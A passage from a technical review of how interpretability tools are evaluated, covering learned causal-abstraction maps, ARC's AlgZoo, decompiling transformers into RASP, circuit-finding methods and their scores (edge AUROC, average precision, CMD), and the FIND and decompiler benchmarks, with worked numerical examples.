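Sutter and colleagues also report a more important limitation, which is that a map had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in its training data. The map had apparently memorized facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses. They conclude that generalization to new inputs should play a central role in this kind of analysis. Their theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

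The philosophical version of this problem is older than neural networks. Some early theories held that a physical system runs a program if a mapping links the system's states to the program's. Critics replied that this condition is so easy to meet that saying a system runs a program becomes trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that the mapping must also preserve the effects of interventions. They acknowledge that this leaves open which mappings to allow, and they too recommend approaching that question through generalization and prediction.

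Another reply is to allow only linear maps, but these would miss any variables that are encoded non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps also sometimes connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. Rotations failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks, while a more expressive kind of linear map could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

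Sutter and colleagues found some support for linear maps in Pythia. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task, while the most complex non-linear maps were nearly perfect from the start. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

These results suggest two controls for any tool that learns its own map. The builder can test the map on inputs that differ systematically from its training data, such as new names or numbers, and can run the same search on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores nearly as well, the high score comes from the map's flexibility. Compiling a program or training with SIIT avoids much of the problem, because the builder decides where each variable belongs before the search. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve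 Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and a program can agree under interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable, so location still needs separate attention.

### Judging an explanation by its estimates

Researchers can also judge explanations of ordinarily trained networks without knowing which algorithm the networks learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released *AlgZoo* for this purpose. It contains small transformers and recurrent networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its hidden neurons after each item.

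ARC judges an explanation by how well it predicts the network's accuracy. The prediction has to come from reasoning about the weights, and ARC compares its error with the error of an estimate made by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. For a network with 95.3% accuracy, for example, 10,000 random inputs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should do at least as well with the same amount of computing. A single prediction could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

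Surprise accounting, a stricter measure, counts in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance. The total includes bits for each fact that must be checked as part of the explanation, such as one bit for the sign of a weight, plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights.

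The networks that ARC has studied most return the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that never makes a mistake. After reading $x_0$ and $x_1$, its two hidden neurons hold

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

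For the inputs 3 and 5, they hold 2 and 0, and the network chooses the first position. For 5 and 3, they hold 0 and 2, and it chooses the second.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, but for some inputs it gives the two numbers slightly unequal weight. ARC found that the weights match to about 1 part in 2,048, which predicts one error in about 13,000 inputs. The measured error rate is very close to that prediction, and estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for two near-equalities at 11 bits each. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training.

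The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every case separately would take too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. This is the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands.

ARC has not managed the same for a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and has 95.3% accuracy. Five of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, sometimes leaving out one of the recent numbers. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to interpret. ARC used the idea of leaving out one number at a time to build a 22-neuron network by hand that reached 99% accuracy. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one, or predict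 the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A program that solves the task, even one based on parts of the network, is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation of the whole network.

This approach needs no list of candidate programs, and it gives partial credit for partial understanding. It also rewards a tool for explaining the network's mistakes, which the generating program cannot explain. However, an explanation can predict accuracy well without being readable. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

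### Turning trained networks into programs

Other researchers try to extract the program from the trained network. An early example is MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). MIPS converts a small recurrent network into a finite state machine (a list of states with rules for moving between them) and searches for Python code that follows the same rules. It recovered working code for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

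Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do something similar for transformers. They begin by rewriting the whole network in a variant of RASP. In the first layer, the residual stream at position i is $Et_i + Pp_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ mark the token and the position, and the matrices E and P turn them into vectors. If Q and K are the matrices that a head uses for queries and keys, its score for reading position s from position i is

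$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^{\top} Q^{\top} K\, (Et_s + Pp_s).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One, $t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_s$, depends only on the two tokens. The matrix in parentheses has a row and a column for each token, so a person can read from it which tokens attend to which. The other three terms relate tokens to positions or positions to each other.

The same rewriting works in later layers, but the number of terms grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues therefore remove every part of the program that has little effect on the output. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple primitives, such as "same token" or "previous position". The method also requires a linear approximation of layer normalization. They count the result as a success if the program's predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

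For networks that find the most frequent character in a string, the full program has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 lines with four. Pruning reduces both programs to three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common one.

Short programs come mainly from networks that generalize to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens.

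| Type of task | Networks generalized to longer inputs | Extraction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes (8 tasks) | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No (3 tasks) | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes (14 languages) | 9 |
| Formal languages | No (3 languages) | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as strings of balanced brackets. The networks had to predict which tokens could come next. The pattern makes sense because a network can apply a general rule at any length, unlike a collection of special cases. But only six tasks lacked a network that generalized, and failure to extract a short program does not prove that the network has none. The approximation of layer normalization caused extraction to fail for brackets nested up to three deep, although it worked for depths of two, four and twelve.

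The extracted programs confirm that the task does not determine which algorithm a network learns. Two networks learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens appears twice. One used an MLP to combine information about three tokens at a time, while the other used only attention. Another network sorted a list by repeatedly finding the smallest number larger than the one it had just written, whereas the usual RASP program for sorting computes each number's final position. The algorithms differ partly because this network writes its answer one number at a time. Still, a builder who used the RASP program as the answer key would have marked a tool wrong for correctly identifying the network's algorithm.

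A match between an extracted program's outputs and its network's is stronger evidence than a match between two unrelated programs, because the extracted program starts as an exact copy of the network's computation. But a match doesn't guarantee a unique answer. At 90% agreement, the program and network can still differ on one input in ten, and different pruning settings can produce different programs, although Huang and colleagues found that these were often similar.

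### Comparing two networks without explaining them

A researcher may be able to tell that two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test for this, the one that separated compiled sorting programs from counting programs. It works as follows:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing only parts outside its circuit, so that the algorithm stays the same.
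2. For each network, check whether its internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of values are close if a linear transformation can convert one into the other with little error.
3. Repeat this n times, and let s be the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was at least as close.

The score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

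If a network's own variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0, so the algorithms probably differ. If its own variant is closer only half the time, the score is 1. If its own variant is closer in 13 of the 20 comparisons from ten rounds, the score is 0.7.

Sun and Toneva applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, because earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this result holds up, researchers could study a model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. However, the evidence relies on the earlier studies both for the expected answer and for identifying which parts were outside the circuits and therefore safe to change. The swaps that Gupta and colleagues made cast doubt on the GPT-2 circuit.

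For a generated task, a builder could write several programs, make a compiled or SIIT network that follows each one, and compare these networks with an ordinarily trained network. A low similarity score against all of them would suggest that the trained network uses some other algorithm. However, the test would treat some different programs as the same algorithm. For example, if each value has its own dimension, a linear transformation can map the intermediate values of "add 1, then double" to those of "double, then add 2".

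## Scoring tools that locate the working parts

If a network is compiled or trained with SIIT, the builder has a list of the true connections and can check a circuit finder's answer against the list item by item. Researchers call these connections edges, so the most common score is named edge AUROC.

### Precision, recall and edge AUROC

Precision is the share of reported connections that are true, and recall is the share of true connections that the tool reports. Most tools score every connection and the user chooses a cutoff, so both numbers depend on the cutoff.

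Suppose a network has six possible connections. Two belong to the circuit, and a tool scores them 0.9 and 0.4. It scores the other four 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows what happens as the cutoff falls.

| Scores of the reported connections | Precision | Recall | Share of false connections reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0/4 |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 1/4 |
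| All six | 2/6 | 2/2 | 4/4 |

Edge AUROC combines all the cutoffs into one number, the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of false connections reported. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Here, two true and four false connections make 8 pairs. The true connection at 0.9 scores higher than all four false ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores average 0.5.

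The number also depends on which circuit sizes the evaluator tries. In their main evaluation, Tan and colleagues use ten, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. If an evaluator tried only sizes two and six in the example above, joining the points this way would give the same tool 0.625 instead of 0.875.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as one connection. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, and many tools score each input separately. SIIT constrains only the head as a whole, so Gupta and colleagues merge the three inputs before scoring. A tool that selects a head's query input when only its value input matters therefore still gets full credit.

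### What AUROC hides when true connections are rare

In Tan and colleagues' test networks, the median circuit contains 5.7% of the connections. Suppose a network has 6 true connections and 100 false ones, and a tool ranks 10 false connections first, then the 6 true ones, then the other 90 false ones. Each true connection ranks above 90 of the 100 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But the top 6 connections are all false, and a user who wants every true connection has to keep the top 16, of which 10 are false.

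Average precision reveals this problem. It averages the precision at each true connection's position in the ranking. The tool above gets precisions of 1/11, 2/12, 3/13, 4/14, 5/15 and 6/16, which average 0.25. In the six-connection example, the average is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

Real tools show the same gap. Tan and colleagues limited each tool to circuits no larger than the true one. Their own method had a median AUROC of 0.946, but under this limit its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall was 0.46. ACDC did better, with a median precision of 0.71 and a median recall of 0.56, but it still missed about 44% of the true connections in the median case.

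### How four circuit finders work

The circuit finders in these comparisons are based on interchange interventions. Here, an interchange intervention replaces a connection's value on a clean input with its value on a corrupted input, which has been altered to change the answer.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) makes these replacements one at a time, working backwards from the output. If a replacement changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Each candidate connection requires one run of the network, so the largest network tested by Tan and colleagues requires 1,520 runs per threshold.

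Removing connections one at a time can leave too many. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts. The first part holds $x_2$, the next two each hold $x_1$, the next two each hold $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where ⊕ means exclusive or, and the last is always 0. The network combines all six with exclusive or. Two equal values cancel under this operation, so the output is $x_2$.

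The first part is enough by itself, but removing any one copy of $x_1$ or $x_1 \oplus x_2$ changes the output. A method that removes one part at a time therefore drops only the last part and stops with five parts instead of one.

Subnetwork probing learns a mask, which is a set of numbers that set how far each component is switched off. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to preserve the output, while a penalty favors keeping fewer components. A stronger penalty gives a smaller circuit. The original version masks components, and Gupta and colleagues count a connection as reported if the mask keeps the components at both ends. An edge-level version masks the connections directly.

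Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the replacements from a few runs of the network, however many connections there are. If component $u$ sends its output to component $v$, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the score as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}.$$

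Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $L$ measures performance on the task. The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes as $v$'s input changes, so the product estimates the total change in $L$. The estimate is exact only if $L$ changes at a constant rate.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces the single gradient with the average gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values. Suppose $v$ returns its input up to a maximum of 1, and $L$ is $v$'s output. If the input is 2 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The output is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and EAP gives the connection a score of 0. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in input gives 2 × 0.5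 = 1, which matches the true drop in output.

### The comparison on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five tools on InterpBench's 16 main networks and compared their edge AUROCs. The table compares ACDC with each of the others. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC result is higher than a randomly chosen result from the other tool, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
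|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the component-level version of subnetwork probing. Its advantage over the connection-level version is less certain, because a strict correction for the ten pairwise comparisons among five tools would lower the usual 0.05 limit for p-values to 0.005. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.099 from 16 networks means only that the test found no significant difference.

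The p-values also look odd beside the effect sizes, since EAP-IG has a larger effect size than connection-level probing but also a larger p-value. Gupta and colleagues report using an unpaired test, but with 16 networks per tool, an effect size of 0.742 would give an unpaired p-value of about 0.02. The published values fit a paired test, which compares two tools network by network and can detect a small but consistent advantage. Pairing makes sense because some networks are harder than others for every tool. However, ACDC did worse than every other tool except EAP on a network that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, and nobody has explained why.

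### Whether the networks favour some tools

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in their SIIT networks may have hurt subnetwork probing and EAP, which both rely on gradients. For classification tasks, EAP used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that answer. The gradient is −0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, but −0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999.

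A very confident network is in the flat region of the loss, like the component whose output stops at 1, and the gradient there is a poor guide to the effect of a replacement large enough to change the answer. This is a more likely cause of EAP's low AUROC than small gradients alone, because dividing every score by 1,000 leaves their order unchanged. EAP-IG also samples points where the answer is changing, which would explain why it did much better than EAP on the same networks (p ≈ 0.0006).

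Later results suggest that EAP's failure may not be general. Tan and colleagues reran the tools on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. When they used every possible cutoff, EAP's median AUROC was 0.960 and ACDC's was 0.979. EAP's mean was only 0.896, so it did badly on some networks. The two studies used different sets of networks and may have set EAP up differently. For example, Tan and colleagues used separate validation data to decide whether to rank connections by their raw scores or by the absolute values of those scores.

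The way InterpBench's networks were trained may also help ACDC. SIIT's strictness loss trains a network so that swapping values outside the circuit barely changes the output, which is almost the same property ACDC tests for. The loss also discourages pairs of unassigned parts that cancel each other, which are the cases where removing parts one at a time fails. Ordinary networks aren't trained this way, so ACDC's lead on InterpBench may overstate how well it would do on them.

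### Training a circuit finder on generated networks

Known circuits can serve as training data as well as test data. Tan and colleagues developed Graph Circuit Learning, which trains one circuit finder on many networks with known circuits and then applies it to new networks. The circuit finder is a graph neural network, which works on items joined by links. Each item is a connection in the transformer, described by the values it carries on clean and corrupted inputs and by the relevant gradients. Links join each connection to those it feeds into. Through message passing, the graph neural network updates each item with information from linked items, then scores it.

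Message passing may help because connections can depend on one another. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the effects of replacing each of two connections and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of replacing both, their interaction is

$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2.$$

Suppose a component returns the larger of two inputs, and both are 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing just one input with its corrupted value leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0, so the interaction is −1. A tool that tests each connection separately would score both as unimportant. Tan and colleagues show that, for smooth functions and small changes, the interaction depends on second derivatives, which EAP ignores.

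The method had a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on 16 held-out networks, compared with 0.926 for a version without message passing. Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks. It reached 0.950 but has to learn a new mask for each transformer. EAP-IG scored higher than both.

The gain from message passing is hard to judge from these medians because they differ by 0.020, while the standard deviation between random seeds is about 0.014 for each version. Other measures show a clearer advantage. Removing message passing lowered precision from 0.53 to 0.38 for circuits no larger than the true one, and lowered the median AUROC, which covers every possible cutoff, from 0.945 to 0.858.

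Keeping similar networks out of both training and testing took some care. Tan and colleagues treated two cases as related if they met any of five conditions:

- The programs are identical once names and constants are blanked out.
- The programs have the same structure of control and expressions.
- An analysis proves that the programs behave identically.
- The circuits are the same after merging each head's inputs.
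- The circuits have the same shape, with components in the same roles.

If one case matches a second and the second matches a third, all three go into the same group. The 25 training cases form seven groups, while the 16 held-out cases each come from a different group. The held-out networks are also larger, with up to 1,520 connections compared with 262 in training.

Tan and colleagues used cross-validation on the training cases to choose among 46 versions of their method. A version they did not choose had a median of 0.962 on the held-out cases, but reporting that figure as their result would have meant using the held-out scores to choose the version. Another version scored 0.931 in cross-validation but only 0.816 on the held-out cases, which shows that results on seven groups can be a poor guide to results on new ones.

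The paper describes the study as preliminary and limits its conclusions to semi-synthetic networks. It does not claim that the method is the best circuit finder, or that the five conditions capture every way two cases can be related. The method may also have learned to rely on features specific to SIIT networks. Unassigned parts in these networks often have nearly constant outputs, so a circuit finder could do well by checking whether a connection's value differs between the clean and corrupted inputs. This shortcut would be much less useful on an ordinary network, where many irrelevant values also change.

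### Known circuits and faithfulness

For an ordinary language model, researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and plots the results as a curve. One of its scores, the circuit–model distance (CMD), is the area between this curve and the line at 1, where the circuit performs exactly as well as the model. A lower CMD is better, and a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size gives a CMD of 0.2.

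Some of *MIB*'s results agree with those from InterpBench. On language models, *MIB* found that EAP-IG beat EAP and most other methods, and that selecting connections worked better than selecting components. On InterpBench's networks, EAP-IG also beat EAP, and subnetwork probing worked better when it selected connections than when it selected components. *MIB* also includes one network with a known circuit, but one network isn't enough to tell whether rankings on language models generally agree with rankings on networks with known circuits.

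Tan and colleagues measured both kinds of score on the same 16 networks, so differences between networks can't explain any disagreement. The table gives the averages, with AUROC calculated from every available cutoff.

| Tool | Edge AUROC | Average precision | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.914 | 0.489 | 0.179 |
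| EAP | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.879 | 0.553 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.847 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.819 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

(For Graph Circuit Learning, the AUROC comes from a different version than the other two scores.)

ACDC and EAP-IG do well on every metric, but the ranking of the other tools depends on the metric. The rank correlation with CMD, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, is only 0.25 for AUROC and 0.68 for average precision. Seven tools are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a high AUROC evidently doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. This is partly because the tools have different objectives. Subnetwork probing trains its masks to preserve the output, while Graph Circuit Learning trains on the true connections. In the example from Hadad and colleagues, $x_1$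 and $x_1 \oplus x_2$ together reproduce the output perfectly but leave out the part that is enough by itself.

There is also no single faithfulness ranking of the tools to compare with the ranking from known circuits. Seth and colleagues note that changing the type of ablation can reverse the order of the tools. Faithfulness scores also depend on how much of the network the evaluator keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower when they kept only the connections ACDC had selected than when they kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, as many studies do.

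Repeated runs on the same model also gave different circuits, although these were largely interchangeable. An ordinary network can have several valid circuits, so low overlap with one of them is weak evidence against a tool. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later entry to the benchmark, combines several tools by taking the average, minimum or maximum of their scores for each connection. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that such combinations were particularly effective, as were methods that filter out components with unstable effects. Running the same combinations on networks with known circuits would show whether they find more of the true connections or just preserve the output better.

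### Controls

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless tool would score. Random rankings average an AUROC of 0.5, but individual results vary widely when the circuit is small. With two true connections and four false ones, a random ranking scores at least 0.875 in 2 of the 15 possible arrangements, or 13%. The evaluator should also try simple rules that exploit how the networks were made, such as ranking connections by how much their values differ between clean and corrupted inputs. A tool that can't beat this rule on SIIT networks may only be identifying idle parts.

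An oracle is an imaginary tool that always returns the true circuit, and its score shows the best possible result. The best possible AUROC may be less than 1 if the evaluator tries too few cutoffs. In the six-connection example, even a perfect ranking would score 0.875 if the evaluator tried only sizes three and six. An oracle can also show that two measures conflict. On InterpBench's `frac_prevs` network, the true circuit gets every answer wrong when mean ablation removes everything else, so a perfect tool would have an AUROC of 1 and an accuracy of 0%.

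A tool that makes random choices needs several runs, and each program needs several trained networks, because a tool's success on one network may depend on that network's random starting point. Averaging over seeds does not add independent tasks, so five runs on each of 16 networks still provide 16 cases rather than 80.

Comparisons between tools should therefore pair their results on each network and count closely related networks as one case. The spread across cases matters as well as the median. Graph Circuit Learning had a median AUROC of 0.946, but its AUROC was about 0.84 or lower on a quarter of the held-out networks.

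## Scoring tools that describe or reconstruct the program

A circuit finder returns a list of connections, which an evaluator can check one by one. Tools that output words or code are harder to score, because many answers can be correct. For the `frac_prevs` network, "the running share of x's" and "the number of x's so far, divided by the number of tokens so far" mean the same thing, and several RASP programs compute it. The evaluator has to decide which differences between answers matter. The table lists five common scores and an error each can produce.

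| Score | What the evaluator does | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the reported program with the generating program symbol by symbol | Rejects b+a because the program has a+b |
| Functional equivalence | Runs both programs on test inputs and compares the outputs | Accepts a+(b+c) for a network that runs (a+b)+c |
| Numerical error | Measures how far apart the outputs are and sets a pass mark | Accepts a constant for a small wave with a large offset |
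| Matching examples | Asks a judge which of several input-output pairs fits the description | Accepts a vague description when the other pairs are obviously wrong |
| Language model as judge | Asks a language model whether the description agrees with a reference | Overlooks small but important differences |

If a tool's output exactly matches the program behind a compiled network, there is little doubt that the tool is right, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Testing for functional equivalence suits tools meant to report behaviour, although it can miss differences on rare inputs. For tools meant to report the algorithm, the evaluator also has to compare the reported program with the network under interchange interventions.

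### FIND's results from 2023

In FIND, the benchmark of small black-box functions, tools write code for numeric functions, descriptions for word-level functions, and both for string functions. Schwettmann and colleagues run a tool's code for a string function on ten inputs and require its outputs to match the original function's exactly. For numeric functions, they allow a small error.

A multiple-choice test scores the tool's description of a function. A language model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs came from the function. The other two pairs come from other functions of the same type. Each function has ten questions, and random guessing scores 0.33. For functions that respond to a concept, the choices are single words.

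GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study. Much stronger models now exist, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the scores with one another.

| Functions | Scored by | GPT-4 agent alone | Starting examples only | Agent with starting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 0.33 | – | – |
| String | Code | 0.23 | – | – |
| String | Description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Concepts | Description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
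| Relations | Description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

On the same string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.23 by code and 0.82 by description. Guessing explains part of the gap. If the scale is adjusted so that 0.33, the score from guessing, becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, then 0.82 becomes 0.73. The rest of the gap probably arises because an incomplete description can still pass the multiple-choice test. Suppose a function reverses a word and then replaces a with b, and the tool reports only the reversal. The tool's code returns "elppa" for "apple" and fails, because the correct output is "elppb". A judge who reads "reverses the word" would still choose "elppb" over "APPLE".

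Starting the agent with ten example words for each function, two of them related to the function's concept, raised its score on concepts from 0.56 to 0.89. Without these examples, it tended to begin with simple words such as apple, dog and car, which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. But GPT-4 also scored 0.89 from the ten examples alone, without running experiments, so the higher score is little evidence of the agent's ability to search. Experiments did help on factual relations, where they raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

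Some of the weaker models didn't experiment. Llama-2 often invented the function's outputs instead of running it, and its descriptions of string functions scored 0.33, the same as guessing.

Multiple-choice questions are especially poor at detecting missed exceptions. For example, a function might return a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The correct answer to one question might then be the pair Peru and "undefined", with the pair ruby and red among the alternatives. A judge who had read only "maps countries to capitals" could choose Peru because no other option includes a country. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on relations with exceptions than on those without, although it almost always missed the exceptions. A harder question would offer both Peru with "undefined" and Peru with "Lima".

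### A wrong answer that passes

For numeric functions, Schwettmann and colleagues compare the true function f with the tool's function g using the normalized squared error,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^2\right]},$$

for x between −128 and 128. The tool passes if the result is below 0.1. One published run shows how badly wrong a passing answer can be. The function was

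$$f(x) = -4.5\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x-5.7)\right) + 5.2,$$

which is a smooth step. It stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and then stays near 0.7.

The GPT-4 agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got outputs of 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but it reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0. The code it wrote returns 9.7 up to −6, follows a curve down to 0.7 at 0, and stays at 0.7 for larger inputs. At x = 5, the code therefore returns 0.7 instead of 8.05.

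The table adds up the squared errors over the 257 whole numbers from −128 to 128.

| Values of x | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| −128 to −6 | 0.0 |
| −5 to 0 | 142.2 |
| 1 to 5 | 373.2 |
| 6 to 128 | 10.0 |
| Total | 525.4 |

The squares of the function's values add up to about 12,649, so the normalized error is 525.4/12,649 ≈ 0.042, less than half the pass mark. The answer passes because the function is flat almost everywhere and the code is right on the flat parts. The error would be 0.35 if it were measured only on the whole numbers from −10 to 10.

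The same mistake also gets a smaller normalized error when the function has a large offset. Adding 20 to both f and g leaves the difference between them unchanged but reduces the normalized error to 0.003. In an extreme case, the function is 5 sin(x) + 20 and a tool answers "always 20". The tool's mean squared error is 12.5 and the function's mean square is about 412.5, so the answer passes with a normalized error of 0.03. Dividing by the function's variance instead would remove this effect. The constant answer would then score about 1, and the misplaced step would narrowly fail with a score of 0.102.

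A nearly correct answer can also score badly. Suppose the function is a sine wave with a period of 6 and no offset, and the tool reports a period of 6.06. The two waves start together but drift apart, and the normalized error is about 0.53. The tool found the right type of function and missed the period by only 1%, yet it scores far worse than the agent that misplaced the step. An evaluator could score the type of function, its parameters and any special intervals separately.

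### Decompiling compiled transformers

Thurnherr and Riesen trained a decompiler on random RASP programs to reconstruct a compiled transformer's program from its weights. Its design is based on Whisper, a speech-to-text model. One part reads the weight matrices, and the other writes the program one symbol at a time. Each line has four symbols, one for the operation and three for its inputs, with "empty" filling any unused places.

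They tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two modes. In the first, it predicts each symbol after seeing the correct program up to that point. In the second, it sees its own earlier predictions instead, as it would in practice.

| Result | Correct beginning supplied | Decompiler working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
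| Functionally equivalent | 41% | 73% |

The paper's summary reports over 30% identical programs and over 70% equivalent ones, but these figures come from different modes. A decompiler working alone produces 26% identical programs and 73% equivalent ones.

Giving the decompiler the correct earlier lines as it predicts each line makes the program as a whole worse. Suppose a program computes two independent values, A and then B, and the decompiler is more likely to put B first. It predicts B for the first line. It is then given the correct first line, A, so it predicts B again for the second. The resulting program computes B twice and never computes A. When the decompiler continues from its own output instead, it writes B and then A, which does the same thing as the original program in a different order.

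Independent steps can be written in different orders, which is one reason that 73% can be equivalent when only 26% are identical. Another is that different operations can give the same output for every input they actually receive. In one program, the decompiler confused the absolute value of x with a function that returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These differ on negative numbers, but the input was a count from `selector_width`, which is never negative. Two programs can compile to the same network, so requiring an exact match penalizes the decompiler for a choice that may be impossible to determine from the weights.

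Thurnherr and Riesen also measure the share of correct symbols. With the correct beginning supplied, about 85% of programs had at least 90% of their symbols right. This measure overstates the decompiler's accuracy. `selector_width` takes one input, so two of the four symbols on its line are always "empty", and a decompiler that has identified the operation can fill them in automatically. One wrong symbol in a program of 40 leaves 97.5% correct, but if that error changes "equal" to "not equal", the program may compute something completely different.

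The functional score probably overstates how well the decompiler would do on new functions, because most randomly generated programs have equivalents in the training data. It is even weaker evidence of how the decompiler would do on networks with trained weights. Tracr always compiles a given program in the same way, so the decompiler can learn the compiler's patterns, but trained weights differ with every random start. The decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it reads, and at that ratio it would be useless for large language models. Huang and colleagues avoid the need for training pairs by rewriting a trained network directly as a program.

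Even a correct program may not be a useful explanation. Thurnherr and Riesen note that a person can need several minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines of RASP do. An evaluator who cares about readability would have to test it separately, for example by asking people to predict the program's outputs.

### AgenticInterpBench and HyVE

AgenticInterpBench, which Khan and colleagues built from 84 InterpBench circuits, tests a tool's descriptions of a network's parts. The tool receives the network, the list of components in its circuit and five input-output examples. For each of the 163 components, it must choose one of five role labels and write a short description. It must also describe the whole network's task.

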